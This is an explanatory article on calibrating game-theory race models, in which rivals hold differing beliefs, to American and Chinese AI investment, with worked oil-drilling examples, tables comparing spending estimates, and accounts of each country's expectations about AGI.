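# Calibrating race models with differing beliefs to American and Chinese AI investment

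## What is a race model in which rivals disagree, and what does calibrating it mean?

A race model is a game theory model in which rivals spend money or effort to win a prize, and the best amount for each to spend depends on what the others spend. Economists use such models to study lobbying, warfare, research competition and the labour market. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied one to AI in 2016, and many papers since have modelled AI competition between the United States and China in this way. The prize in these papers is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, although sources differ on the exact threshold.

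American companies and investors put several times as much money into AI as Chinese ones do, and many analysts say the two countries expect different things from it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes America as "obsessed" with the race to AGI and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Americans justify historic levels of investment by the productivity gains they expect soon, while China makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, believing that these will spread gains through the economy without the risk of a bubble.

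If these analysts are right, part of the spending gap may come from differing beliefs about AI. A country that expects an enormous prize within a few years has reason to spend more than one that expects a useful set of tools. A race model with differing beliefs lets researchers check this explanation with numbers.

Not everyone accepts the premise. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, treats it as an open question whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. CSIS itself finds the contrast real but thinks it hides harder questions about industrial policy, capital markets and how well each economy absorbs new technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and that the race to AGI that does exist runs mostly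 between American companies. A modeller can account for some of this by giving China a very low estimate of the prize. But if most Chinese AI spending has nothing to do with the prize, the model will wrongly attribute that spending to the race.

### The parts of a race

Two oil companies, Alder and Birch, drill for the same field. Whoever strikes first keeps it, and neither gets its drilling money back. Each company's chance of striking first equals its share of all the drilling. Both think the field is worth 100 million dollars. (The figures here are invented.)

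Suppose each company spends 25 million dollars. Each then has an even chance at 100 million, which is worth 50 million on average, so it expects to come out 25 million ahead after paying for the drilling. If Alder spends 30 million instead, its chance rises to about 54.5 per cent, but it expects to come out only 24.5 million ahead. If it cuts back to 20 million, it expects about 24.4 million. The same is true for Birch. Neither company gains by changing its own spending alone, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. Yet together they spend 50 million dollars to get the same even odds they would have had by drilling one cheap hole each.

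Suppose both companies read the same geological survey, but Birch's geologists now value the field at only 25 million. In the new equilibrium, Alder spends 16 million and Birch spends 4 million. Alder has an 80 per cent chance of winning and expects a profit of 64 million, slightly more than if it spent 12 or 20 million. Birch expects a profit of 1 million and can't do better by spending any other amount. Alder values the field four times as highly as Birch does and spends four times as much. It also spends less than it did against an equal rival, because a rival that spends less is easier to beat.

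Games like this, in which every player pays whether or not it wins, are called contests. This one is a lottery contest, or Tullock contest, because each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) covers both this contest and the all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win. Unequal valuations are not unusual in this literature. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) derives the equilibrium for any number of players and shows that, with three or more, those who value the prize too little relative to their costs stay out.

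### What rivals can disagree about

Alder and Birch disagree about the size of the prize, but they could also disagree about its date. They could both expect a field worth 100 million, with Alder expecting to sell oil at once and Birch expecting to wait twenty years for a pipeline. At a discount rate of 7 per cent (the yearly rate at which a company marks down future gains), Birch's 100 million is worth about 26 million today, so Birch drills almost as little as if it thought the field was small. Doubt about whether the oil is there has the same effect, since a one-in-four chance of 100 million is worth 25 million to a company that cares only about averages. Size, date and probability combine into a single number, each side's valuation of the prize today. If the players play the game only once, nothing else about their expectations matters. Over several years the date also matters separately,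 because a rival who expects the prize late can wait and spend later.

Private information works differently from differing beliefs. If Birch had drilled a secret test well, its low spending would be a clue, and Alder ought to lower its own estimate. In a race with differing beliefs, Alder knows what Birch thinks and concludes that Birch has misread the survey, so it doesn't treat the low spending as a clue and carries on drilling. The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman varies what competing teams know about capabilities, but not their opinions of the prize. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, or know only their own, or know everyone's, and each then decides how much safety to give up for speed.

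Birch may also gain less from the same field, perhaps because it owns no refinery, without anyone being mistaken. The calculation uses only the valuation, so this case looks the same as a difference in belief, and spending alone cannot distinguish them. The distinction matters because new evidence can close a gap in beliefs but not a gap in interests.

A well-known argument holds that rivals who can all read the same survey should not go on disagreeing. It comes from a result that Robert Aumann published in 1976, which the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) sets out. If two people start from the same beliefs before any evidence comes in, and their present opinions are common knowledge between them, then those opinions must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.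 In the textbook's account, talking back and forth changes the two opinions, and if the talk ends with both opinions common knowledge, they have become the same.

Lasting disagreement therefore requires at least one of those conditions to fail. For AGI, the most likely failure is that the two sides start from different beliefs. No earlier race of this kind has shown Washington and Beijing what the winner gains, so their different first guesses can survive a long run of public evidence. Their opinions may not be common knowledge either, because people discount what others say when money is at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the firms investing most in AI often make the most aggressive claims about how soon AGI will come. A Chinese official who sees those claims as marketing has no reason to adjust their own forecast towards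 them.

### Calibration, forwards and backwards

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameter values from outside evidence, or choosing them so that the model reproduces observed figures, and then working out what else the model implies. Statistical estimation instead finds the values that best fit a sample of many observations, and it also produces a margin of error. A single race between two countries doesn't provide a sample of races, so calibration gives no margin of error, and the modeller has to vary the chosen values by hand to see how much the answer changes.

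One model can use both methods. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, contains a formula with an exponent and a scale factor. The exponent can be estimated statistically, because multiplying every investment figure by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The scale factor would change in proportion, and the study instead sets it to match the level of AI investment in 2024, which it treats as a proxy for the size of the market that investors anticipate.

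Calibrating a race forwards means starting from what each side says it expects, turning that into valuations, and computing the spending that follows. The weak step is turning expectations into valuations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the chance of catastrophe when a state races towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in almost every field) at 15 per cent. It cites median forecasts of human extinction of around 5 per cent, an older survey in which the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes came to 31 per cent, and a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51.4 per cent put the chance of outcomes that grave at 10 per cent or more. Fifteen per cent is a fair reading of this evidence, but 10 or 25 per cent would be too.

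Working backwards means inferring the players' beliefs from their spending. An onlooker who knows only that Alder spends 16 million on drilling and Birch spends 4 million can work out that Alder values the field at 100 million and Birch at 25 million, provided that the lottery rule holds and both companies are free to choose how much they spend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly treats the investment of the big American technology firms as an "implicit forecast" of transformative AI, but lists reasons for caution. Firms may spend because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, whatever they think about when transformative AI will arrive. A handful of very rich companies with few comparably attractive investments may also spend heavily without much conviction.

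The fear of losing is the lesser worry, because a race model already counts it as part of the value of the prize. Constraints on spending are a bigger problem. Suppose that Birch agrees with Alder that the field is worth 100 million but owns too few rigs to spend more than 4 million. Alder's best reply is still to spend 16 million. Both firms then spend the same amounts as they would if Birch were a sceptic, so an observer who infers from the spending that Birch is a sceptic would be wrong.

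Working forwards also lets the modeller test the prediction against observed spending, and a bad miss means that the beliefs or the model need changing. Working backwards fits the model to that spending, so the only check left is whether the implied valuations resemble anything the two sides have said.

### What published models of the US-China race assume

Most published models treat the rivals as alike. For example, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The outcome depends on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the shared danger of haste. Both countries have the same information, perceptions of benefit and risk, and payoffs. The reward for being first is a single number, already discounted and adjusted for uncertainty, so it reflects how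 much AGI would be worth, when it would arrive and how likely it is. A second version runs over many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each, again the same for both countries.

This makes sense for Abraham and colleagues' question of when cooperation can hold. But it cannot explain a spending gap, because in every stable outcome they consider realistic, the two countries do the same thing.

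They acknowledge this and list eleven assumptions that later work could alter. One entry is almost exactly the subject here. It says that "countries may have differing perceptions based on the same information", and that a game that allowed for this would change both payoffs and choices. They list private information separately, as incomplete information. Under asymmetric payoffs, they note that one country might gain more from being first or push more of the risk onto others. They also note that their model combines the gains from developing AGI with the gains from spreading and adopting it, and cite evidence that the United States may care more about the former and China about the latter.

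The rest of the list ranges more widely:

- A country that comes second might profit from the leader's efforts, perhaps by more than the leader does.
- Haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the hasty country down, or speed might turn out not to raise the risk.
- The danger might be greater when both countries accelerate than when one does.
- Larger rewards might come with larger (or smaller) dangers.
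- The chance of AGI might change from year to year, or AGI might never arrive.
- Governments might move in turn instead of at the same moment.
- Companies and other states are racing too.

Later papers have mostly extended race models in ways other than letting rivals disagree. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a one-shot game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. He then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which reduces stability, and finally shared risks that build up over time and could make cooperation possible. His abstract does not mention disagreement about the prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives two competing economies the same objective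 and the same weight on outdoing each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other. They point out that states act on the perceived cost of losing control of superintelligence, but they leave to future work the case where the two states perceive that cost differently.

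*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models rivals with clashing beliefs. Two states race to deploy AGI first, and a failure ruins both of them whoever causes it. While they agree about safety, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, because each would suffer it either way. Tan then lets each state believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's, though they cannot both be right. Going second now looks more dangerous than going first, and the extra incentive to deploy equals the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the perceived gap in safety. If a state puts the catastrophe at 1,000 and thinks itself ten percentage points safer (invented figures again), the incentive grows by 100. So the more a state fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan's states agree about what AGI is worth, but the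 effect of their disagreement about safety is a good reason to expect disagreement about the prize to matter as well.

Eight literature searches, six of preprints and two of the wider web, found no race model that gives the United States and China different beliefs about the size or date of the prize and sets its parameters from their AI investment. A further search, limited to papers since August 2026, failed to run, so such a model may still exist. The closest is *Power Couple?*, which sets its parameters from American, Chinese and European investment but addresses a question about energy. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies after they adopt AI agents and notes that quantitative comparisons of the two "remain limited", but it does not model a race. Any figures for a race between these two countries with differing beliefs,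 including those below, are for now illustrations based on published inputs.

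## How much are the United States and China spending on AI?

In the lottery contest, Alder outspent Birch four to one because it valued the oil field four times as highly. If the same model fits the United States and China, the ratio of their AI spending equals the ratio of their valuations, so a calibration depends heavily on an accurate spending ratio. Analysts' estimates of the spending ratio for 2026 range from just under 4 to more than 10. They differ mostly because analysts count different things, and partly because some analysts made their forecasts earlier in the year than others.

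### Four estimates for 2026

The lowest ratio of American to Chinese spending comes from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, the team expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI this year. Of this, $160 billion is capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and $60 billion is for training models and running them for users. The team puts American spending at $840 billion, 3.8 times as much.

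The team presents this total as a correction to the usual comparison, which counts only the capex of large technology firms. It says China spends about one-eighth as much as the United States on that measure. Both ratios can be right, because counting only large firms leaves out more of the Chinese total than of the American one. If the large American firms spend around $790 billion, one-eighth of that is about $99 billion, which leaves some $60 billion of Chinese capex to other spenders, such as telecoms operators, smaller cloud companies and state-backed projects.

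The ratio of 3.8 may still understate the American lead, because The Korea Times gives no breakdown of the $840 billion. If that figure is capex alone, it should be compared with China's $160 billion, which gives a ratio of 5.3. If it also covers training and running models, only $40 billion to $100 billion is left for them, since other analysts put American capex alone between $740 billion and $800 billion. Serving customers probably costs OpenAI and Anthropic about $47 billion a year between them, going by the revenues and profit margins in *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), and training is an additional cost. Adding the $60 billion on the Chinese side to capex also counts some money twice, because when a model developer rents computers from a cloud company, part of its bill pays for a data centre that is already in the capex figure.

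In September 2026 the American research firm Rhodium Group published a study of 13 listed Chinese firms. It expects their capital spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103 per cent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan or $139 billion (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, so the United States is spending five to nearly seven times as much. The American figure in that comparison is about $800 billion of data-centre investment, or 5.8 times the Chinese firms' $139 billion, according to 世界新聞網's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*, a Chinese-language news report.

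The two accounts of Rhodium's study differ on whose spending the 932 billion yuan covers. Stan attributes it to the 13 firms, while 世界新聞網 gives it as the total for China's AI infrastructure. The national reading looks more likely. 虎嗅 names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the company whose capex is growing most this year, and ByteDance has long been privately held, so it should not be on a list of listed firms. If Stan's reading is correct, the national total is higher and the true ratio is below 5.8. Either way, the figure covers infrastructure, so it leaves out researchers' salaries and the other running costs of developing models.

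The Economist's estimate is the most lopsided. Its article, which appears in Hindustan Times as *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*, says that Chinese technology giants will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres in 2026 as their American counterparts, whose spending may pass $740 billion. If American spending were $740 billion, Chinese spending would be below $74 billion. The article acknowledges that capex figures miss some Chinese effort, such as smaller firms' work on getting good results from inferior chips.

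The estimate of less than a tenth now looks too low. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium's count in 世界新聞網, including about 132 billion yuan in the second quarter. If they keep up the second-quarter pace, they will spend about $70 billion over the full year, not counting ByteDance.

### Why the forecasts moved during the year

Chinese spending jumped in the spring. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined capex of 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, only 18 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. They spent about twice as much in the second quarter, an increase that earlier forecasters had no reason to expect.

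Late in 2025 Goldman Sachs expected leading Chinese internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026, Lee reports. *AI大战*, a news item from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, gives a later Goldman estimate of $100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, and more than $750 billion for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Capital Group, an American investment manager, puts the Chinese figure at $118 billion and the American one at $791 billion. The highest Chinese figure is from the rating agency Moody's, which expects China's leading technology companies to spend between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global. Moody's expects the six largest American data-centre companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026. Nearly all the movement in the ratio comes from the Chinese forecasts, which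 have more than doubled, while the American ones differ by about 8 per cent from lowest to highest.

Past spending is safer to compare than forecasts, but the ratio still depends on which companies are included. In the second quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported combined capex of $107.9 billion, 5.5 times the total for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Adding Amazon raises the American total to $164.9 billion and the ratio to 8.5. This second ratio overstates the gap because it includes Amazon, the biggest American spender, but still omits ByteDance from the Chinese total.

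### What the totals leave out

Goldman argues that capex by the large companies understates Chinese effort because the state leads much of the investment. Its main example is a plan to put 2 trillion yuan into a national computing network between 2026 and 2030. Lee reports only that the authorities were considering the plan and had not settled its details. Spread evenly, the money would come to 400 billion yuan a year, or about $60 billion. Adding all of that to Rhodium's total would bring China to about $199 billion and cut the ratio of American to Chinese spending from 5.8 to 4. This is an upper bound, because some of the money would probably go through companies that Rhodium already counts.

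The other public sums are much smaller. China's national AI investment fund, launched in 2025, has 60 billion yuan and is probably the $8.2 billion fund for start-ups that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) mentions. For the United States, Lee cites about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026.

Much of the Chinese state's money also goes to suppliers rather than to the companies building AI models. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have provided 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and mostly state-owned banks have provided another 14 per cent. Private investors mainly finance the model developers. Data-centre operators' purchases of these suppliers' chips already appear in capex, so adding the state's investment in the chipmakers would again count some spending twice.

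China's three big telecoms operators are state-controlled and build data centres, but comparisons of "tech giants" usually omit them. A team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University includes them in its 2025 forecast of 490 billion yuan, which also covers Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other leading companies, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Bank of America forecast 700 billion yuan, or $98 billion, for all Chinese AI capex in the same year, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Capital Group's figure for the major technology companies alone is $57 billion. These three reasonable definitions of Chinese AI investment give totals that differ by a factor of up to 1.7.

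**Leased capacity.** A company that rents a data centre pays for it over many years, and most of the cost may never appear in its capex. Moody's finds that the six American giants have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre lease commitments, more than $820 billion of it for leases that have not begun. Chinese companies rent data centres abroad, where they can use Nvidia chips they cannot import. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia records the building as its own investment, so the money appears in neither the American nor the Chinese total. Stan reports that Washington moved in November 2026 to block this access to chips.

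Leasing is common inside China as well. According to 虎嗅, 54.3 per cent of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator repays the leasing company over time. Totals based on technology companies' accounts can miss this spending. The American commitments are far larger, but they cover so many years that it is hard to say how much belongs to 2026.

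The gap between American and Chinese spending is widest in private investment in AI companies. According to Stanford University's AI Index, this investment was $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out government-backed funds (方 2026, *美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%*). Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year, so counting them would narrow the gap but not close it.

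The imbalance continued in the first half of 2026, when American AI companies raised 2.46 trillion yuan in deals of at least 100 million yuan and Chinese companies raised 126.2 billion, according to *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？* (杨, 2026). The American total was 19.5 times as large, although China had more deals of that size, 77 against 71. Including smaller deals and robotics and chip companies brings the Chinese total above 300 billion yuan.

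Venture funding totals measure money raised, which a company may spend over several years. Model developers also pay much of it to cloud companies, which use the income to build data centres. Adding venture funding to capex would therefore inflate the American total more than the Chinese one. For a race model, venture funding is more useful as evidence of how much investors hope to gain than as a measure of spending.

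### The series from 2024 to 2027

The earliest estimate here is Zhang's figure of 310 billion yuan, or about $43 billion, for China in 2024. None of these estimates covers both countries before 2025.

| Estimate, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, large firms and telecoms operators (Zhang) | 43 | 69 | – | – |
| China, major technology firms (Capital Group) | – | 57 | 118 | – |
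| China, leading technology firms (Moody's) | – | 65 | 140–165 | 140–165 |
| China, AI infrastructure (Rhodium) | – | 64 | 139 | 193 |
| United States, major technology firms (Capital Group) | – | 425 | 791 | – |
| United States, six largest data-centre companies (Moody's) | – | – | over 785 | near 1,000 |
| United States, data-centre investment (Rhodium) | – | – | about 800 | – |

Rhodium's 2025 figure in this table is back-calculated from its growth rate. That figure and Zhang's all use an exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

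Capital Group's series is the only one that covers both countries in both 2025 and 2026. In it, the ratio of American to Chinese spending falls from 7.5 to 6.7 between those years, while the gap widens from $368 billion to $673 billion. Both countries are spending far more, and China's spending is growing slightly faster from a much smaller base.

Rhodium's estimates are harder to compare across years. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites Rhodium as finding that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. Ten times $64 billion would be $640 billion, about 50% more than Capital Group's American figure for that year. The two Rhodium comparisons must measure different things, so the fall in the ratio from ten in 2025 to 5.8 in 2026 doesn't show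 that China is catching up that fast.

It is uncertain whether the ratio of American to Chinese spending will rise or fall after 2026. If Chinese spending is at the bottom of Moody's range in 2026 and at the top in 2027, the ratio rises from 5.6 to about 6. With Rhodium's $193 billion for China in 2027 and Moody's figure for the United States, it falls to 5.2. Rhodium's 2027 forecast is itself unclear, because reports of it also give "more than 1.2 trillion yuan", which is only $179 billion at the exchange rate used for 2026. Rhodium may have meant something closer to 1.3 trillion yuan or assumed a stronger yuan.

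### What a dollar buys

The yuan has already risen enough against the dollar to affect the figures. Bank of America's 2025 estimate implies a rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, and Rhodium's 2026 figure implies about 6.7. At those rates, Chinese AI infrastructure spending that grows by 103 per cent in yuan grows by about 116 per cent in dollars. A modeller who works in dollars would mistake the extra growth for a change in how much China wants to win.

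Rising prices also inflate the spending figures. Chinese imports of integrated circuits were worth 58 per cent more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, but their volume grew by only around 8 per cent, according to BOFIT, which points to a sharp rise in memory chip prices. Some of the gap may come from a shift towards more expensive types of chip, and many of the chips go into phones and other goods. Still, when spending on AI infrastructure doubles, the computing power it buys probably grows by much less.

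Land, construction and some equipment cost less in China than in America, and Moody's and Goldman both find that Chinese data centres are cheaper to build. The Economist puts China's GDP at two-thirds of America's, but a third larger after adjusting for purchasing power, which implies that a dollar buys about twice as much in China across the whole economy.

That factor of two does not apply to all AI spending, because chips trade at world prices. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their capital expenditure on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs, though they are now shifting towards domestic ones. If only the rest buys twice as much as it would in the United States, Rhodium's $139 billion is equivalent to $174 billion to $209 billion of American spending, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to between 3.8 and 4.6. This rough illustration assumes that Chinese data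 centres are as cheap, relative to American ones, as Chinese goods in general.

The United States has the advantage in chips. Export controls keep the best chips out of China, restrictions on Nvidia's products raise the cost of developing models there, and Huawei's alternatives perform less well. Chinese companies have about one-eighth of the computing power of their American rivals, according to *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg.

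The gap is much smaller in electrical capacity than in spending. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China had 28, a ratio of 1.9, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global's digest. Those totals include ordinary data centres that have little to do with AI, and they built up over many years, whereas the spending figures cover a single year. But they fit the pattern that Chinese money goes much further on land, buildings and power than on advanced chips, and a race to AGI probably depends more on the chips.

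For a race model, these adjustments matter more for estimating each side's chance of winning than for inferring its beliefs from its spending. Suppose that Alder still values the field at 100 million dollars and Birch at 25 million, but Birch can now drill each hole for half of what Alder pays. In equilibrium, Alder spends about 22 million and Birch about 5.6 million. Alder still outspends Birch four to one, but each of Birch's dollars buys twice as many holes, so Alder's chance of winning falls from 80 per cent to 67. In a lottery contest with a constant price per hole, valuations can therefore be inferred from the ratio of dollars spent, while the chance of winning depends on the ratio of holes drilled.

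### Measures and ratios

The ratios below divide the American figure by the Chinese one. Spending is for 2026 unless the row gives another date.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | $220bn | $840bn | 3.8 | Chinese capex, training and running of models; American contents unclear | The Korea Times |
| Chinese capex against the same American total | $160bn | $840bn | 5.3 | Like for like only if the American figure is capex alone | The Korea Times |
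| AI infrastructure capex (Rhodium) | $139bn | about $800bn | 5–6.7 | 13 listed firms or the whole country, depending on the account | Stan; 世界新聞網 |
| The same, adjusted for purchasing power | $174–209bn | about $800bn | 3.8–4.6 | Illustration: only spending other than on foreign chips goes further | Calculation from the row above |
| Leading technology firms (Moody's) | $140–165bn | over $785bn | 4.8–5.6 | Company capex; most leases left out | Caixin Global |
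| Major technology firms (Capital Group) | $118bn | $791bn | 6.7 | Company capex | Lee |
| Four Chinese and five American giants (Goldman) | $100bn | over $750bn | 7.5 | Company capex, without telecoms operators or state projects | 华尔街见闻 |
| Large technology firms (China Finance 40 Forum team) | – | – | about 8 | Company capex | The Korea Times |
| Technology giants' data centres (The Economist) | under $74bn | over $740bn | over 10 | Probably based on forecasts that are now too low for China | Hindustan Times |
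| Venture deals of at least 100 million yuan, first half of 2026 | $19bn | $367bn | 19.5 | Money raised, not spent | 杨 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 23 | Leaves out government-backed funds | 方 |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 28 GW | 52 GW | 1.9 | All data centres, not only those for AI | Caixin Global |
| Computing resources of AI companies | – | – | about 8 | Chinese companies against American rivals | Dir.bg |

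## What do American and Chinese actors expect from AI, and when?

Americans are spending between four and ten times as much on AI as the Chinese. If differing beliefs explain part of that gap, the Americans who control the money should expect AGI sooner, or expect more from it, than their Chinese counterparts. Many analysts think they do. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy of long-term development.

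Within each country, the people who run AI laboratories, the companies and investors who pay for data centres, and the officials who write national plans can expect different things from AI, and they control very different sums of money. A modeller who assigns each country a single belief has to decide whose belief to use.

### American laboratories name dates

Most of the dates in this debate come from the heads of American laboratories. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research helps produce a better AI, which then does the same. He thought AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, so by January 2027 at the latest. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated system that builds its own successor in 2028. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab,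 gives both dates in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. She calls recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human help) the dominant theory in American frontier laboratories of how AGI will come about.

Neither man was giving a date for AGI in the sense of AI that can do most or all cognitive work. Writing software is one occupation, and a system that can design its successor might still be poor at many other things. The theory connects the dates to AGI. Someone who accepts it expects other abilities to follow soon after AI research speeds itself up and might put AGI a year or two after 2028, but someone who rejects it could accept both dates and still expect AGI to take decades. Qian notes, as one reason for doubt, that some people in the field think the organisational side of AI development, such as managing projects, will be harder to automate than the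 coding.

The theory also affects the size of the prize. According to Qian, people in San Francisco and Washington reason that whoever starts the self-improvement loop first wins, because the lead compounds. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart and each doubles its AI's ability every six months (invented figures). The leader is always twice as capable, but the follower always reaches the same point six months later. The lead grows only if better AI shortens the doubling time, so that the leader's next doubling takes five months, then four. A laboratory that expects this will see almost the whole value of AGI as a prize for being first, while one that expects a constant six-month lag will see the prize as six months of extra sales, which may still be a lot of money.

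Amodei has at times talked as if he expects America's lead to grow. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported in early 2025 that he hoped for a world led by the United States alone, provided that America reached AGI before China. By September 2026 he was asking for slower development of frontier AI so that people could deal better with its risks, according to *阿里巴巴发布号称性能最强AI晶片 加码数据中心建设* (2026) in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. The head of a company that sells frontier models has little to gain from asking for a slowdown unless he takes his own forecasts seriously, although a slowdown that also bound his rivals would hurt him much less.

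American experts disagree about how soon AGI is achievable, and ChinaTalk uses Altman and the computer scientist Yann LeCun to represent the two ends of the debate. The laboratories' dates are therefore at the early end of American opinion, and they come from people who need investors to believe them.

### What American investors are paying for

Cloud companies pay for most of the American build-out, and their reasons are harder to establish. Brookings attributes the spending to the race to AGI and CSIS attributes it to expected productivity gains, but both are describing the companies from outside. A cloud company might also build data centres because its customers want more computing than it can supply. In that case, its budget is evidence about demand over the next year or two, but hardly any evidence about AGI.

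Multi-year plans are more informative than one year's budget. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Plans on that scale make sense only for companies that expect demand to grow a great deal, so these companies can't believe that AI has already peaked. But fast growth in ordinary business use could justify the plans without AGI.

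The prices that investors pay for AI companies have the same problem, because a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify the same price as a good chance of a large one. In early 2025, ChinaTalk put OpenAI's value at $300 billion and Anthropic's at $61.5 billion. CSIS says that American capital markets allow companies such as OpenAI to reach high valuations on limited revenue. Investors who pay those prices are clearly betting on something much larger later, but they need not think it likely. If a company would be worth $10 trillion after reaching AGI first and nothing otherwise (invented figures again), a 3 per cent chance of success makes it worth $300 billion, ignoring the delay before the payoff.

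The federal government has said more about how large AI's effects will be than about when they will come. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by CSIS, describes AI as a combination of an "industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", but gives no date. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race", and others have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. These views matter for export controls and power-plant permits, but they explain very little of the spending on AI because federal AI contracts are tiny next to the companies' budgets.

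Some prominent Americans also think AGI is the wrong target. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that AGI distracts American technology firms while China prioritises near-term uses. It also cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, who want the United States to move closer to the Chinese approach, and Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the country is racing towards the wrong finish line. Their criticism of an American bet on AGI supports the view that the bet exists, but it also makes it harder to treat "the American belief" as settled.

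Americans also disagree about what China believes. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". In December 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball thanked God that China did not strike him as very "AGI-pilled", and worried about what would happen if that changed. In a race model with differing beliefs, each side knows what the other believes. If American companies wrongly believe that China is racing for AGI, they will spend more than the simple model predicts.

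### Beijing's plans

ChinaTalk defines the slang term "AGI-pilled" as describing someone who believes that AI able to surpass people in essentially every kind of thinking is likely to arrive within years, not decades, and that this justifies very large investments now.

By that definition, Chinese policymakers mostly do not qualify. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a target for leading the field, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The more recent AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through the economy. Chan lists manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services among its targets. Qian cites the analyst Poe Zhao, who finds that the government's 2026 agenda still puts concrete deployment targets ahead of general AI ambitions.

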